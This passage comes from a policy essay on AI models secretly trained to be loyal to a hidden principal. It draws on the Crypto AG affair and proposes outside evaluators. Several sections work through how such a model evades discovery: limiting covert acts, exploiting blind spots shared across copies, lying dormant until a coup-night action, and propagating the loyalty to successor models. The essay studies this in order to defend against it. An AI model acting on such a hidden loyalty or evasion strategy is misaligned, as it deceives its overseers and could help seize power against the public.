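The calculation assumes that the acts are independent, meaning that getting away with one doesn't change the chance of getting away with the next. That is unlikely for copies of one model, which would tend to hide things in similar ways from similar checks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no existing check can detect what the copies do, and that otherwise each act has a 1 in 5,000 chance of discovery. A single act still carries an overall risk of 1 in 10,000, but the risk across many acts can't exceed 50%, whereas with independent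 acts it would approach 100%.

| Covert acts | Chance that all go unnoticed if they are independent | Chance if there is an even chance that no check works |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 50% |

A principal with a blind spot to exploit could therefore go undetected for much longer than the simple calculation suggests. But suspicion can build up, making each later act riskier. An auditor may dismiss one unexplained delay, but after the third he will probably start looking for more.

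Discovering the loyalty in one copy may expose every copy at once, because copies of a model share their weights. Investigators who find it in a tax office's copy have also found it in the army's. By contrast, a captured spy may not know who the other spies are, and his arrest does not show how to identify them. Investigators can also question the same model repeatedly without alerting a human accomplice, and the supplier can warn every customer.

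Discovery would not necessarily stop the model immediately. A government may need months to replace it, as the six-month phase-out planned for Claude suggests. The office that found the loyalty might also keep it secret, out of embarrassment or to avoid alerting the principal while it gathers evidence.

The principal is therefore more likely to be discovered if he uses the AI's full reach. In the earlier example, 1,000 slanted memos changed about 50 decisions. If each memo has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being detected, the chance of discovery is about 10%, which an ambitious minister might accept. Changing 5,000 decisions across the whole government would take 100,000 memos, and he could expect about ten of them to be detected. He would do better to let nearly all the copies work honestly and use only the few that matter most to him.

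### Waiting for one large move

A secretly loyal model could avoid most of this risk by doing nothing for its principal until it had a chance to act decisively. It would write honest summaries for years, so there would be no covert acts to detect. Hezbollah's pagers worked in much the same way, passing messages normally until the day they exploded.

A secretly loyal AI is more likely to succeed with one large action than with prolonged interference, even if people are certain to notice the large action, because they may not be able to respond in time. If a model disables the army's radios on the night of a coup, the soldiers will know within minutes, but the plotters may hold the ministries by morning. If the model interfered with the radios for two years, somebody would almost certainly investigate.

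The objection that action raises the risk of discovery is much stronger against slow influence than against a sudden attack, but a sudden attack requires a model that controls something more important than memos.

A principal who waits also can't tell from years of honest summaries whether the loyalty worked, whether later training has weakened it, or whether the model will recognise the moment he has in mind. Testing it creates evidence, and defenders might find the loyalty by the same test. A plotter who has recruited a garrison commander can at least meet him again and judge whether he is still willing to act.

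A model that hasn't yet acted can also be discovered, because its secret loyalty is already in its weights. Developers and buyers can examine the model while it waits, and each year gives them more time and perhaps better methods. The arithmetic above covers only discovery through acts, so the principal still runs some risk of losing a model that has done nothing.

### How long the access lasts

A cipher machine can stay in use for decades. According to Crypto Museum, by 1980 the NSA was reading 82% of the traffic from Hagelin's mechanical machines, including the C-36, a 1930s design, and the M-209, which American troops had carried in the Second World War. AI companies, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, so a principal who waits five years for the right crisis may find that the model he corrupted went out of use four years earlier.

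If an office adopts a new version every six months and each change has a one-in-five chance of removing the loyalty, the chance that the loyalty survives ten changes over five years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real figure would depend on how the company builds each version. The loyalty might survive if the company starts from the old weights, but not if it trains a new model from scratch on clean data.

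The weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines did not last as long as the machines, so the owners kept their access by restoring them. The NSA mathematician who designed the HC-500's cipher meant it to last at least 20 years, but Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer, found the flaw within two years of its launch. The NSA patched it in 1979. Widman then wrote a replacement, released in 1981, that looked secure to outsiders but that the owners could read just as easily.

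Weakening the machines produced witnesses inside the firm. In 1978, after Egypt complained about its teleprinter encryption, Spörndli devised a change that made it unbreakable. The NSA insisted on a weaker version, and after an internal crisis the firm sent Egypt the NSA's design. His colleague Mengia Caflisch developed a strong data encryptor, and the factory had built 50 of them before the NSA could weaken the rest. The owners allowed the sale of these 50 because the buyers were banks. Many engineers grew suspicious when managers replaced their designs with worse ones from outside. Widman found explaining this to his colleagues the hardest part of his job.

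A chief executive who secretly controls the training of his company's models would be in a similar position to the CIA and the BND. He could try to have the loyalty trained into every new version, but each one would give his engineers another chance to notice. A foreign agent who corrupted one training run might have no way to do it again, especially if the company had tightened its security or dismissed his accomplice.

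If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a loyal model might pass its loyalty on without further help from its principal. Replacing the model would then no longer offer much protection, and the principal would lose much less by waiting. People could still check the new model, but they might learn very little if they relied on the old one to do it.

### The defenders' advantages

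Outside testing has missed loyalties and hidden goals that researchers planted in models for study. But defenders have some advantages against an attacker that they lack against accidental misalignment.

The most useful clue for investigators is that a secret loyalty benefits somebody. An accidentally misaligned model might pursue almost any goal, but investigators can list the people who might want a loyal one. They might start with about 25 names, such as leaders of rival states, senior officials at home and the heads of AI companies. Adding everyone with access to the training of leading models might bring the list to between 500 and 2,000 people, which is still few enough to test a model for loyalty to each. The list would miss a backer nobody had thought of, though, and a model might serve a cause or an organisation instead of a person.

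An attacker who uses a company's own AI systems to carry out the work has to give them instructions, and reviewers can check the messages that people send to those systems. This is probably easier than checking everything that thousands of AI researchers produce, but it helps only if the company keeps records of the messages and someone independent of the attacker reads them. If the attacker is the chief executive, the company's security team may not be independent enough.

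Catching a conspirator can protect future models. The company can dismiss him, prosecutors can charge him, and others in the industry will know not to hire him. Accidental misalignment has no culprit, so the next training run may produce the same problem. But catching a conspirator works less well against a foreign intelligence service, which can replace the agent and try again.

Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can also practise detecting secret loyalties by planting them in test models and studying how those models differ from clean ones. They may not find a reliable sign of tampering, but they can try to copy the attacker's methods, which they could not do if the misalignment had arisen by accident. They can compare models from different suppliers too, since a loyalty planted in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

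These advantages make secret loyalty easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, but accidental misalignment is so hard to detect that secret loyalty could still be difficult to defend against. The advantages also depend on defenders wanting to find the loyalty, and officials may not want to if the model serves their own president.

### An evaluator outside the executive

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to solve this problem with an evaluator of its own. The evaluator would have a legal right to test both the models government bodies use and the commercial versions most offices run. It would check whether the models put the law and the Constitution above any official in the executive branch, then report to Congress and publish what it could. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make the same case in another version of the commentary and suggest that Congress could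 revive its Office of Technology Assessment for the job.

As an example of executive pressure on companies, the Foundation describes how Biden White House officials pressed social media platforms during the pandemic to remove posts they considered misinformation, while officials publicly discussed changes to the law and antitrust action. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

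Independent researchers could start testing sooner, because congressional offices mostly use products that anyone can buy. The Foundation hopes this would create a habit of outside testing that a later government could not end without attracting attention. It also thinks AI companies might welcome the tests, because a company under pressure to favour an official could reply that testers would detect the favouritism. With current methods the company could not be sure of this, but even a moderate chance of exposure might deter an official with a career to lose.

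Switzerland's experience supports giving an outside body its own right to obtain evidence. In 1994 the parliamentary delegation repeatedly asked the police about their Crypto AG inquiry, but it never learned what the foreign intelligence service knew. It looked into cryptography again in 2007 and 2009, but the defence ministry did not mention Crypto AG. According to SecurityWeek, the Swiss government did not learn of the arrangement until late 2019. When the delegation finally investigated, it could demand the intelligence service's operational files, which proved especially valuable.

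Access to the design seems to have helped Switzerland protect itself. GPDel believes that Crypto AG never supplied Swiss authorities with weak machines, and considers it important that the authorities could check the equipment or even influence its design. It concludes that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because only domestic development allows such checks. Most countries could not follow this rule for advanced AI, since they have no domestic supplier that can match the leading companies. They could still require access for inspectors as a condition of buying.

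The more an evaluator can see, the more damage it could do. The Foundation acknowledges that the access that lets a government check a model also gives it a way to shape the model. The Foundation is concerned about the executive, but a congressional evaluator would answer to politicians too. A powerful committee chairman might press it to approve a model that favoured him, or to fail one that did not. A dishonest employee could steal a model or tell a conspirator what the tests had missed.

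Congress could reduce this risk by allowing its evaluators to examine models but not change them, and by having the companies record everything the evaluators do. It could also keep the executive's evaluators in place, so that each side could challenge the other's findings. Widman thought Crypto AG's joint ownership had similarly kept the CIA and the BND honest with each other, and he was uneasy when the CIA became the sole owner. But joint ownership gave customers little protection, because both owners wanted to read their messages. Likewise, two evaluators would be much safer than one only if they answered to people who did not want the same model to win.
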